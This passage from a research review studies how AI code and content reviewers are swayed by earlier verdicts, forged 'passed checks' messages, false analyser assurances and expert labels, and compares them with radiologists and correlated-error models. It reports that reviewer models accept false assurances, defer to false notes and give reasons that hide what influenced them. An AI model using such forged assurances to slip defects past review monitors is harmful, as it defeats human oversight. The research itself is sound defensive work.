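An attacker can exploit this if the earlier result appears in text that the programmer controls. Shahriar and colleagues added a forged list of passed checks to the message accompanying a code change. Each model then cleared some of the vulnerabilities it had caught without the message, from 6% for Gemini to 67% for LLaMA 3.3. Some of the smallest changes may be random, but the largest are far too large to be.

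### Earlier verdicts on other items

Some pipelines save money by having a model judge many items in one conversation. The model sees its verdicts on earlier items when it judges the next one, though they are no evidence about whether that item is sound. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether these earlier verdicts affect the model's judgement. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about 63 items, such as whether some code was ready for production, a comment was appropriate or a meal was healthy. They judged each item alone and after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions and answers. The earlier answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split.

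The model's most common answer changed in 15.3% of comparisons with the blind baseline. The rate was 29% for code, 11% for comments and 6% for meals. Five earlier verdicts had about as much effect as 50. In a smaller test with two models, five "no" verdicts had the same effect whether they came at the start of a long conversation, at the end or throughout.

The effect was about twice as large for items where a model's blind answers were most inconsistent as for items it always judged the same way. Similarly, Shahriar and colleagues found that labels matter more for defects that are hard to see.

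The direction of the effect is less certain. Temkit reports an average shift of about five percentage points towards "no". But under the paper's formula, the negative result after a mostly "no" history means that "no" became less common. In the two models with word-probability data, "yes" also became more likely as the first word of the answer after both mostly "yes" and mostly "no" histories.

A balanced history changed the answers by 10.1 points, almost as much as the 11.3 points for a mostly "no" history. When Temkit replaced the earlier judgements with 50 trivia questions, the shift on code items fell from 30 points to 5 for GPT-4.1 Nano and from 45 to 18 for Llama 3.2 3B. The presence of earlier judgements may therefore matter more than whether most of them were positive. The verdicts in these histories were correct, so they may have served partly as examples of the standard to apply.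 Even if they sometimes helped, the model's verdict on an item still depended on which items came before it.

Code was the most affected subject in this experiment, but code reviews were the least affected texts in Kapetanovic and colleagues' study, where their scores fell by only 0.05 on average. This may be because the judges in that study had detailed scoring criteria, whereas "ready for production", the standard used for code in this experiment, is vague. When five people sorted Temkit's items into clear and borderline cases, they agreed least about the code.

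### Whether written reasons reveal the influence

If a reviewer always mentioned the labels that influenced it, a human could use its reasons to decide how far to trust the verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Ghahroodi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this, using labels about a text's author or date rather than earlier verdicts. Six models, all now old, chose the better of two responses and briefly explained why. Each model judged every pair twice, with the labels swapped the second time. If it chose the first response more often when that response had the favoured label, the label had influenced it.

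| Model | Labels | Task | Difference made by swapping labels | Reasons that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | From 2025 or 1950 | Factual answers | 30 points | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | From 2025 or 1950 | Stories | 71 points | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Educated or uneducated author | Factual answers | 51 points | 76% |
| Qwen3-235B | Educated or uneducated author | Stories | 74 points | 13% |
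| Qwen3-235B | Black or white author | Factual answers | 3 points | 46% |

The reasons the models gave for their choices were a poor guide to which labels had influenced them. GPT-4o and Claude were strongly influenced by dates that they never mentioned. Qwen often mentioned the author's education when judging factual answers but rarely did so for stories, where education influenced it even more. It also mentioned the author's ethnicity in almost half its reasons, although ethnicity had little effect on its choices.

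The format may have contributed to this, because Marioriyad and colleagues asked the model for its choice before its reason. A model that reasons at length before its verdict might reveal more.

Brown and colleagues used another language model to compare each judge's work with and without an expert's note. In 67% to 75% of the cases where the note led a Claude judge to abandon a correct verdict, the judge had investigated, stated the right conclusion and then deferred to the expert. A person would have to read the whole record, not just the final verdict, to see this. The open-weight judges failed in more varied ways, which also included inventing evidence and ending the search too soon.

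Short technical explanations can hide the influence better. In one of Shahriar and colleagues' tests, GPT 5.2 flagged nine vulnerable functions only when the prompt attributed them to a leading security engineer. All nine verdicts were correct, but only two explanations identified the real defect, while two were partly right and five were wrong. In one function, duplicate names could crash the program, but GPT 5.2 warned of a "potential dangling pointer", a reference to memory that is no longer valid. The code had no such problem, and the explanation gave no hint that the verdict depended on the author's job title.

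## Why AI reviewers check false alarms and accept false assurances

A reviewer can verify a note about a particular line by reading that line, but a label such as "SAFE" gives it nothing to look up. Liu and Gao tested how often language models verify notes of the first kind. Most of their models read the line when a note reported a problem, but were much less likely to do so when it reported that a check was already there.

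### One function with six sets of notes

The code came from PrimeVul, a collection of real C and C++ functions that pairs each vulnerable function with its repaired version. A good auditor flags the vulnerable version and clears the repaired one. The main tests used 187 pairs from 60 projects, including TensorFlow and the Linux kernel. Liu and Gao chose defects that an auditor might find by reading the function alone, such as a missing limit on an index, and excluded functions longer than 150 lines.

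The researchers wrote their own static analyser so that they would know which of its notes were true. The models then audited the same functions under six conditions.

| Notes shown to the model | Functions |
|---|---|
| None | 374 |
| All true notes | 374 |
| True notes about the operations that the repair affects | 189 |
| True notes about other operations only | 183 |
| False assurances, on vulnerable functions | 83 |
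| False alarms, on repaired functions | 97 |

For the unrepaired GPAC function, Liu and Gao replaced the true concern about the missing lower limit with the false assurance that line 12 checks for negative values.

In the repaired function, line 11 rejects negative values. A false alarm on this version replaces the true note about the check with the old concern about the lower limit. A model can refute the false alarm by reading line 11, just as it can refute the false assurance by reading line 12.

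### What the false notes did

The table shows how the first four model configurations responded to false notes, compared with true notes about the same operations.

| Model | Vulnerable functions flagged: true notes → false assurances | Repaired functions cleared: true notes → false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash, no reasoning | 75% → 64% | 67% → 79% |
| DeepSeek Flash, with reasoning | 87% → 90% | 37% → 55% |
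| DeepSeek V4 Pro, with reasoning | 97% → 83% | 29% → 32% |
| Qwen-Plus, no reasoning | 88% → 87% | 31% → 39% |

False assurances cut detection by 11 points for DeepSeek Flash without reasoning. The drop for V4 Pro was about as large, but it wasn't significant because that model audited only 29 of the vulnerable functions. Both versions of DeepSeek Flash cleared significantly more repaired functions with false alarms than with true notes, which is the opposite of the intended effect.

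Liu and Gao devised their measure of asymmetry after seeing these results, so they wrote down a prediction and tested it on seven new models from four vendors. False assurances cut detection by 19 points for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, 14 for Qwen3.7-Flash and 13 for Qwen3.7-Max. The other three models had no significant drop. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the 11 configurations.

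Across the seven new models, false assurances moved verdicts 11 points towards "safe", while false alarms moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable". The average asymmetry was +0.16 (95% interval 0.10 to 0.24). It was positive for every model except Kimi K2.6, which flagged nearly every function and hardly responded to either kind of false note.

Some of the asymmetry could arise because models that already flag most repaired functions can flag few more in response to a false alarm. But that would bring the alarm shift close to zero, and the average shift was negative. DeepSeek Flash without reasoning cleared 67% of the repaired functions with true notes, so it could have flagged many more when given false alarms, but it flagged fewer.

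The size of the harm is less certain than its direction. On 300 new pairs, the 11-point loss for DeepSeek Flash without reasoning shrank to six points and was no longer significant, while Qwen-Plus, which had seemed unaffected, lost 11 points. When Liu and Gao pooled all their samples, both models lost eight points. The losses of 13 to 19 points in the newer models come from a single sample of 83 functions and could also shrink.

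These losses are also measured against reviews with true notes, which may have helped the models. For DeepSeek Flash without reasoning, true notes about the relevant operations raised detection by about six points over a blind review, although this gain wasn't significant. If the gain is real, false assurances lowered detection only about five points below a blind review, and the rest of the 11-point loss came from replacing a true note that raised a useful concern.

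### Failing to check or unable to check

The models' written answers suggest how the asymmetry arises. When a note raised a false alarm, the model typically went to the operation, quoted the check that the note had reported missing, and called the note a false positive. When a note gave a false assurance, the model more often repeated it as fact and moved on to other operations. Liu and Gao attribute the asymmetry to models starting a search when they read an alarm and ending it when they read an assurance.

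They used a rule that looked for telltale phrases to count the answers that disputed a note. DeepSeek Flash without reasoning disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. The other two DeepSeek configurations and six of the seven newer models also disputed false alarms more often than false assurances. Qwen-Plus disputed false assurances more often (45%) than false alarms (36%), which fits its apparent immunity on these functions.

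The real gap between how often the reviewers rejected false alarms (80%) and false assurances (28%) is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because the rule for detecting disputes missed about a quarter of them. Two language models labelled a sample of the answers, and their labels implied that the reviewers rejected 70% to 81% of false alarms and 43% to 50% of false assurances.

The number of notes may also have contributed, but not enough to explain the gap. Liu and Gao's counts imply about three false assurances per vulnerable function and more than four false alarms per repaired one, so a model had more chances to dispute an alarm. If the model was equally likely to dispute each note, independently of the others, a 28% dispute rate with three notes would rise to only about 38% with the larger number.

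Liu and Gao tested whether DeepSeek Flash without reasoning could recognise false assurances at all. They gave it the notes in a separate call and asked it to check each claim against the code.

| Claim | Share that the model refuted |
|---|---|
| False assurance | 76% |
| False alarm | 79% |
| True assurance | 2% |
| True concern | 45% |

The model refuted false assurances almost as often as false alarms. It rarely rejected true assurances, so it was not just disagreeing with everything. This is good evidence that in ordinary audits it accepted many false assurances because it didn't check them. In a preliminary study, the same model made no errors in 337 claims about the structure of short Python programs. Printing the cited line beside a false assurance helped only when the prompt asked for a check.

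However, the 76% may overstate how well checking works on a real analyser's mistakes. The checking prompt defined a refuted claim using the example of a cited line that lacks the check it is supposed to contain. Liu and Gao had fabricated their false assurances in this way, so the prompt described the kind of error the model had to find. A real analyser's mistake might depend on several lines and be much harder to detect.

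A difference also appears when results are counted by function instead of by individual claim. Among 57 pairs with both kinds of false note, the model refuted every false alarm on 48 of the repaired functions but every false assurance on only 36 of the vulnerable ones. Part of the asymmetry may therefore come from a difference in ability.

The 45% figure for true concerns suggests that false alarms do so little harm also because this model rejects many alarms, whether true or false. The radiologists in Nishikawa's study similarly ignored 71% of the correct CAD marks. Resistance to false alarms is less reassuring if it comes partly from dismissing real ones.

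### Why a missing check is harder to establish

A reviewer can refute a false alarm by finding the check that exists, but refuting a false assurance can require following every path to the operation to establish that there is no check. Reading line 12 of the GPAC function is enough to refute the note's citation, but a cautious reviewer might still wonder whether another line performs the check.

Liu and Gao's data give this explanation some support. The model refuted 93% of the false alarms that restored the concern the repair had removed, as in the GPAC example, and these alarms are the most directly comparable to the false assurances. It refuted only 70% of the alarms that claimed some arbitrary operation was unchecked, which lowered the average to 79%.

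Language models more generally have difficulty noticing when something is missing. Fox, Markham and colleagues (*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, 2026) tested eight designs of AI judge on clinical notes of the kind another AI might draft from a consultation. Each judge read the consultation transcript and scored two versions of the note, one of which contained a planted error. When the error was an addition or alteration, the judges gave the faulty version the lower score 79% to 94% of the time. When the error was a missing fact, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

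Fox and colleagues argue that the question "is anything missing?" gives a model no text to examine. They cite earlier work that attributes the problem partly to attention, the mechanism language models use to relate pieces of text to each other. A gap contains no text for attention to pick out. Doctors don't seem to have the same weakness. In another experiment, they caught omissions about as often as other errors.

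A false assurance is easier to check than an omission in a clinical note, because the reviewer knows what to look for. Knowing this makes an absence easier to detect, but it can still be missed. Fox and colleagues tested two methods in which models listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Detection improved, but the methods still caught only 25% and 37% of the notes with omissions.

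Liu and Gao could not rule out two further explanations. Models trained to be agreeable may more readily accept statements that reduce their work, and a prompt that asks for a security audit may make alarms stand out. The prompt also described the analysis as exact for the function's own code, which gave the models a reason to trust the notes. But that description applied equally to alarms and assurances, so it can't explain why the models treated them differently.

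An experiment could test whether models accept false assurances more readily than false alarms even when the assurances are easier to refute. The false alarm could report something that isn't there, such as a second release of the same memory, so the reviewer would have to establish an absence to refute it. The false assurance could state that nothing releases the memory before a certain line when something does, and the reviewer could refute it by finding the line that releases the memory. If models still accepted the assurance more readily, the difficulty of proving absences could not be the main cause.

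### How radiologists compare

The evidence from radiology agrees with the code-audit results on some kinds of annotation. The table gives one result for each kind.

| What the earlier stage left | AI reviewers | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| A false alarm about a particular place | Liu and Gao: no significant loss of accuracy in 11 configurations | Taib and colleagues: median specificity rose from 21% to 39% |
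| A false assurance about a particular place | Liu and Gao: detection fell by up to 19 points | No direct counterpart |
| A false "safe" or "normal" verdict | Shahriar and colleagues: Claude's misses rose from 27% to 39% | Bernstein and colleagues: misses rose from 3% to 33% |
| A false "vulnerable" or "abnormal" verdict | Shahriar and colleagues: Claude's false positives rose from 63% to 84% | Bernstein and colleagues: unnecessary scans rose from 51% to 86% |
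| No mark on the defect | Barely tested | Taib and colleagues: median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% |

Specific false alarms did little harm in either field, but false verdicts did harm whether they reported a problem or none. This suggests that false alarms are harmless only when the reviewer can easily check them. A reviewer can go straight to a marked patch of tissue or the place where a check is supposedly missing, but the word "abnormal" gives no location to inspect. The vague expert note that swayed Brown and colleagues' AI judges fits this pattern.

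Even among verdicts, reassuring ones may influence reviewers more than alarming ones. In Bernstein and colleagues' experiment, the two false labels raised error rates by similar numbers of percentage points, but radiologists working without AI had hardly missed any of these cancers. The false "Normal" label therefore multiplied the odds of a miss by about 18, while the false "Abnormal" label multiplied the odds of an unnecessary scan by about 6. This comparison is very uncertain because only four cancers were falsely labeled "Normal".

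Radiologists and AI reviewers may also resist false alarms in different ways. Liu and Gao's models examined the flagged operation and found the supposedly missing check. Taib and colleagues' readers may have only glanced at false marks and dismissed them out of habit.

Some radiologists are swayed by false marks. In the experiment on brain aneurysms, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) found that false AI findings led inexperienced readers to recommend 21 follow-up MRI scans, compared with nine when they read the same images without AI. Very experienced readers recommended slightly fewer scans with AI. Two readers said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. A language model has no such liability, so this reason for deferring to alarms may apply only to people.

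The readers also explained why they trusted the software when it marked nothing. Many assumed that its makers had tuned it to miss as little as possible, and they showed little concern about aneurysms it might have overlooked. A tool tuned that way should produce more false marks than missed aneurysms, so it makes sense to examine its marks sceptically and to be somewhat reassured when there are none. Code auditors might treat scanners similarly, since scanners are notorious for false positives. Liu and Gao did not test whether models reason like this.

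A small pilot suggests that AI reviewers may not always resist false alarms. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) asked four Claude models 20 yes-or-no questions about radiology images. Each model answered from the image alone, then answered again after receiving a false finding. When the finding came from an analysis tool, the models abandoned between 8% and 83% of their correct answers, and the newest model was the most resistant. When the finding was a sentence attributed to a radiologist, they abandoned 77% to 89%.

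False reassurance was not obviously more persuasive in this experiment. When the tool denied a real finding, the models abandoned between 17% and 88% of their correct answers, close to the rates for all the questions. With only 13 to 18 usable cases per model, the pilot could easily have missed a moderate difference. The lack of a clear asymmetry is also consistent with checkability mattering, because a finding in an image is harder to confirm than a line of code.

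Checking a claim doesn't help if the reviewer interprets what it finds to fit the claim, as one of the newest model's answers shows. The model first wrote that both halves of the diaphragm had a normal domed shape, with no flattening to suggest overinflated lungs. After receiving the radiologist's supposed opinion, it reported overinflated lungs and the loss of the normal dome. The model went back to the image, or at least described it again, and its new description matched the false alarm.

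### What silence does to an AI reviewer

The strongest results in radiology concern unmarked cancers, while those for AI reviewers concern written notes. These are different findings, because a written assurance is a statement that someone can test, whereas a reviewer misled by the absence of a mark or note has drawn the conclusion itself.

Researchers have barely tested how omissions in earlier notes affect AI reviewers. The closest test is a condition in Liu and Gao's study in which the analyser's notes were true but covered only concerns elsewhere in the function, leaving out the operations that the repair affected. Compared with having no notes, these notes changed DeepSeek Flash's accuracy by 0.00 without reasoning and by +0.01 with it. By contrast, in the study by Alberdi and colleagues, human readers using CAD recalled fewer of the cancers that it had marked in the wrong place than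 readers without it.

The lack of an effect on accuracy doesn't prove that missing notes are harmless to these models. The result combines vulnerable and repaired functions, so a model that became equally reluctant to flag both would show no change. The concerns in the notes could also have made the models more suspicious, hiding a reassuring effect of the missing notes. Finally, the models weren't told in the prompt that an operation without a note was safe, and they might respond differently if told that a trusted scanner had found nothing else.

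Liu and Gao's preliminary study suggests how gaps in a list could matter. They tested DeepSeek Flash, without reasoning, on 30 pairs of functions. It judged both versions correctly in ten pairs without notes and 11 with them, but in only five or six when they presented the same notes as a checklist of points to settle. After working through the list, the model judged more functions safe. It may have treated the end of the list as the end of the audit, as a radiologist might stop searching after examining every CAD mark. But it could also have wrongly settled a concern on the list, and 30 pairs with one model are too few to tell which happened.

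Shahriar and colleagues' statement that code had passed its security checks means almost the same as leaving the code unmarked, because both suggest that an earlier stage found nothing. For five models, the statement changed detection by about four points on average, compared with 11 for an explicit "SAFE" verdict. If less explicit reassurance has less effect, an unmarked function might have even less. But the statement is visible text, and a model may not notice at all that marks are missing.

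Outside radiology, people do draw conclusions from missing marks. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025), a study of a tool that highlights fallacies in web pages, discusses the implied truth effect, in which people believe unlabelled content more because other content has a warning label. One participant said the highlights could make people assume the rest of a text was fine. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) examined clinicians working with an AI that could withhold predictions it was likely to get wrong. Withholding them reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives. Language models might have picked up similar assumptions from human writing, but neither study tested whether they had.

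A direct test would be easy to run. An experimenter could show a model the same vulnerable and repaired functions under three conditions: without mentioning a scanner, after telling it that a scanner covered the function and attaching the empty list of alerts, and after telling it that the scanner skipped the function. If the empty list lowered detection compared with the other two conditions, the model would be treating the absence of alerts as evidence that the code is safe. Adding a true alert about another operation would then show whether marks elsewhere strengthen the effect, as they seemed to for the radiologist Poller and colleagues tested.

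## How shared errors and visible verdicts weaken a chain of reviewers

In a pipeline where a flag from either of two stages stops an item, the second stage helps only by catching problems the first missed. Suppose the first stage misses 20% of problems, and the second misses 29% of those when it can't see the first stage's result. Then 5.8% of all problems (0.20 × 0.29) get past both stages. If seeing that result raises the second stage's miss rate on those problems to 61%, then 12.2% get past both.

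Of the cancers the AI missed, radiologists in Taib and colleagues' study also missed 29% without the AI's output and 61% with it. These figures are only an illustration and may not apply to AI reviewers.

| Second reviewer | Share of the first stage's misses that it also misses | Problems that escape both |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly independent, with the same 20% miss rate | 20% | 4.0% |
| Blind | 29% | 5.8% |
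| Sees the first result | 61% | 12.2% |
| Always repeats the first verdict | 100% | 20.0% |

The first stage leaves 20 of every 100 problems unflagged. The second stage catches 14.2 of those 20 if it can't see the first stage's result and 7.8 if it can, a drop of almost half.

Reviewers can miss the same problems because some problems are hard for everyone. This would explain why reviewers who don't see the first verdict still do worse than reviewers whose errors are strictly independent. Seeing the first verdict can cause additional misses. Hiding it prevents those, but not the misses caused by shared difficulty.

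### Problems that are hard for every reviewer

Software engineers studied shared difficulty in the 1980s, when they had separate teams write versions of the same program, hoping the versions would not fail together. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson with 27 versions and a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Even so, groups of three versions, in which at least two had to be right, were about ten times as reliable, on average, as single versions.

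Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A theoretical basis for the analysis of redundant software*, developed a model that helps to explain such results. Applied to review, it starts from the difficulty of each problem, θ, which is the probability that a reviewer of a given type will miss it. Two blind reviewers of that type both miss the problem with probability θ × θ. Averaged over all problems, this gives

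P(both miss) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The squared mean is the result for strictly independent reviewers, and the variance is what shared difficulty adds. Variance is never negative, so two reviewers of the same type do worse than strict independence would suggest unless every problem is equally hard. In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) proved that the formula also holds for methods of finding faults in a single program, which is closer to code review.

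Suppose reviewers miss 5% of easy problems and 35% of hard ones, and half of all problems are hard. The mean miss rate is 20%, and its square is 4%. Each type of problem is 15 points from the mean, so the variance is 0.15², or 2.25%. Adding the squared mean and the variance gives the share of problems that both reviewers miss, 6.25%. The second reviewer misses about 31% of the problems that got past the first, compared with 20% of all problems, because seven in eight of those that got past are hard.

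In the extreme case, reviewers always catch the same 80% of problems and always miss the other 20%. Their mean miss rate is still 20%, but a second review adds nothing. A language model that gives almost the same verdict on every run is close to this extreme, because its chance of missing each problem is near 0 or 1. Running it again would find few new problems, even if the second run didn't include the first run's results.

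Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to cover different types of reviewer, A and B:

P(both miss) = mean of θ for A × mean of θ for B + covariance of the two

The covariance is positive if the same problems tend to be hard for both reviewers. It can also be negative, if problems that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and the pair then does better than it would if their errors were independent.

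Littlewood, Popov and colleagues illustrated this with an experiment on two simulated railway signalling programs, each with eight planted faults. Twenty-seven students looked for the faults by reading the code and 36 by running tests. The researchers estimated how hard each fault was to find with each method from the share of students who missed it, then used these estimates to calculate how many faults different pairs of reviews would miss.

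| Pair of reviews | Faults missed in program 1 | Faults missed in program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two code readings | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two rounds of testing | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if strictly independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

In program 2, 94% of testers missed one fault that only 15% of code readers missed, and 81% of code readers missed another that only 28% of testers missed. A tester paired with a code reader therefore did better than if their misses had been independent. This mixed pair was also the best in program 1, where the covariance between the two methods' miss rates was slightly positive. Testing was less effective on average in both programs, yet adding it to a code reading helped more than adding a second code reading. Each program had only eight faults, so the exact percentages could easily differ elsewhere.

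Different reviewers may still make the same mistakes if they work from the same instructions. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites Bishop's finding that ambiguities and omissions in the specification were important sources of shared faults. An unclear review policy could likewise cause shared errors in a chain of AI reviewers.

### How often AI models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, and so did more accurate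 models, even when they came from different companies.

When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, that model marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. Judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company.

The 60% figure doesn't show how often two reviewers would both miss a problem, because it counts only questions that both models got wrong. If the only possible verdicts are "safe" and "vulnerable", two reviewers who are both wrong about an item always agree. The relevant measure for a review chain is how often both reviewers are wrong about the same item.

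Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often nine models from seven families were wrong on the same pairs of sentences. The models read 1,000 pairs and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each model was wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs. All nine were wrong together on 51 pairs, compared with less than one expected if their errors had been independent.

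The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Kohli used a standard formula to convert this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

For nine judges, this gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the number above about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single model's 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best model beat the panel.

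Even when all nine models gave the same answer, they were wrong on 29 of 319 pairs, or 9%. But Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer and deliberately included many pairs on which the annotators disagreed. Some of the models' shared errors may therefore have been reasonable interpretations. Shared errors could be rarer where the right answer is clearer, such as whether code is missing a check.

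Choosing models from different families may help less than expected. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open-weight models from five families on true and false claims. They compared families using probes, small classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

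The effect is small because joint misses also depend on each reviewer's own miss rate. If the two miss rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the correlation between misses is *r*, then

P(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two reviewers each miss 20% of problems, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of problems both miss from 9.8% to 8.2%. But if this is done by replacing one reviewer with a model from another family that misses 25%, the share is 9.5%, and most of the benefit is lost. If the replacement misses 27%, the mixed pair is slightly worse than the original. A designer who picks a weaker model for variety could therefore end up with more missed problems.

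Some shared errors are detectable without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72." If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, these contradictions accounted for 30% to 78% of the models' shared errors. In the remaining cases, at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which is consistent and so looks like a correct answer.

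### Whether a different model finds more

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether a second review is more useful if it comes from a different model. Song used 30 items, a mix of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. According to the experiment's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all 30. It then reviewed them in fresh sessions, without access to the conversation in which it wrote them. GPT-5.4 also reviewed them, and neither model saw the other's findings.

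| Reviews | Planted errors found, out of 150 |
|---|---|
| One by Claude | 56 (37.3%) |
| One by GPT-5.4 | 64 (42.7%) |
| Two by Claude | 64 (42.7%) |
| One by each | 85 (56.7%) |

The mixed pair found 14 percentage points more of the errors than two Claude reviews (95% interval 6.7 to 22.0). But a single GPT-5.4 review found as many as two Claude reviews, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. On the texts where both GPT-5.4 runs succeeded, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, which was not a significant difference. Song acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the benefit of a different model from that of a more capable one. Reviews by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, were no better overall than Claude's.

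The two models tended to miss the same errors. Claude missed 94 and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses had been independent, both models would have missed about 54 of the same errors. They both missed 65, which implies a correlation of about 0.31. This is close to Gorbett and colleagues' figures, although the tasks were very different.

The data also have problems. Claude's original review outputs are lost, and the findings survive only in files that another Claude session copied them into. Song excluded one run of a different type of Claude review after finding that most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files. The remaining Claude records are unverified. GPT-5.4 ran in a tool that could read files in its working folder, and there is no record of which folder that was. None of its findings mentioned the answer files, but it could still have had access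 to them.

An automatic matcher identified which planted errors each review had found, and nobody checked its matches by hand. It compared keywords with descriptions in Korean, while 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the main comparison were in English, so it may have undercounted the errors Claude found. Across runs, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%. The published comparison uses the highest figure from each range.

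Song also tested the idea on existing data from another benchmark. Reviews by two different models found only 0.5 points more of the faulty responses than two reviews by the same model (95% interval −1.2 to 2.2). A different model is a plausible choice for a second review, but these results don't show how much it adds over using the best available reviewer twice.

### How agreement stops adding information

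The reviewers in these experiments worked separately. Reviewers who can see each other's verdicts may agree even when their own evidence supports different verdicts. In 1992, the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described how this can happen among perfectly rational people and called it an informational cascade.

Suppose half of all items are defective and each reviewer's own reading of an item is right 70% of the time. The reviewers' errors are independent among defective items and among sound ones. The reviewers work in turn, and each sees the earlier verdicts but not the reasons for them. When the evidence is evenly balanced, a reviewer follows its own reading.

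1. The first reviewer thinks the item is sound and clears it.
2. The second reviewer also thinks it is sound and clears it.
3. The third reviewer thinks it is defective. This reading multiplies the odds of a defect by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or 2.33, but each earlier clearance multiplies them by 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or 0.43. The reading cancels out one clearance, which leaves odds of 0.43, or a 30% chance of a defect. The third reviewer therefore clears the item.

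The third reviewer would have cleared the item whatever its own reading was, so the fourth reviewer learns nothing from that verdict. The fourth is in the same position as the third and also clears the item, as does every later reviewer.

The first two reviewers both misread a defective item 9% of the time. Once they have cleared it, no later reviewer will catch the defect. By contrast, three blind reviewers would all clear a defective item 2.7% of the time, and ten would do so about six times in a million.

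Visible verdicts also make the reviewers' agreement weaker evidence that an item is sound. After three blind clearances, the chance that the item is defective is about 7%. If each reviewer saw the earlier verdicts, the chance is about 16% after three clearances and still about 16% after ten. Someone who counted every clearance as a separate judgement would be much too confident that the item is sound.

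Each reviewer in the example makes the best decision it can about the item. But the reviewers pass on only their verdicts, which leaves later reviewers worse off because they never learn that the third reviewer thought the item was defective. If the third had also passed on its own reading of the item, the fourth could have used it.

Cascades are more dangerous when reviewers find the same items difficult. The third reviewer treated the two clearances as separate pieces of evidence. If the second reviewer always makes the same mistakes as the first, the two clearances count as only one piece of evidence. The third reviewer's own reading would then balance them exactly, and it should flag the item. A reviewer that overestimates how independent the others were will give up its own reading too easily.

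AI reviewers may not need two verdicts to start a cascade. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, a single note from a supposed expert was enough to overturn correct verdicts. Song also mentions an earlier pilot in which one model ran three stages in sequence. The later stages could see earlier conclusions and produced only "sycophantic confirmation". The pilot is weak evidence, and Song does not rely on it.

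### Double reading with and without the first decision

Many European breast screening programmes have two people read every mammogram, so they provide evidence about real chains of reviewers. A second reader who doesn't see the first reader's verdict can catch many cancers that the first reader missed. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018) studied 99,013 Dutch mammograms. The first readers found 616 cancers, and the second readers found another 82 by recalling 612 more women. About 13% of these additional recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 21% of the first readers' recalls.

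*Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading* (Klompenhouwer, Voogd and colleagues, 2015) compared the two methods on 87,487 Dutch mammograms from a screening programme that switched between them every month. Sensitivity was 83% when the second reader was blind to the first reader's decision and 76% when they knew it. Blind reading also led to more false recalls, 2.6% of women instead of 2.2%.

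This programme referred every woman on whom the two readers disagreed, so a woman recalled by the first reader had further tests whatever the second decided. Visible decisions could therefore lower sensitivity mainly by making second readers more willing to clear women whom the first reader had cleared. This resembles the effect of unmarked cancers in the CAD experiments. The share of cancers missed rose from 17% to 24%, a factor of about 1.4, whereas it doubles in the opening illustration.

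A much larger English study, *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021), found a different pattern in the records of 1.1 million women at 43 screening centres, where a third reader or a group settled disagreements. The figures below are estimates for women attending their first screening.

| First reader's decision | Second reader recalls the woman, blind | Second reader recalls the woman, not blind |
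|---|---|---|
| Recall | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| No recall | 2.33% | 2.32% |

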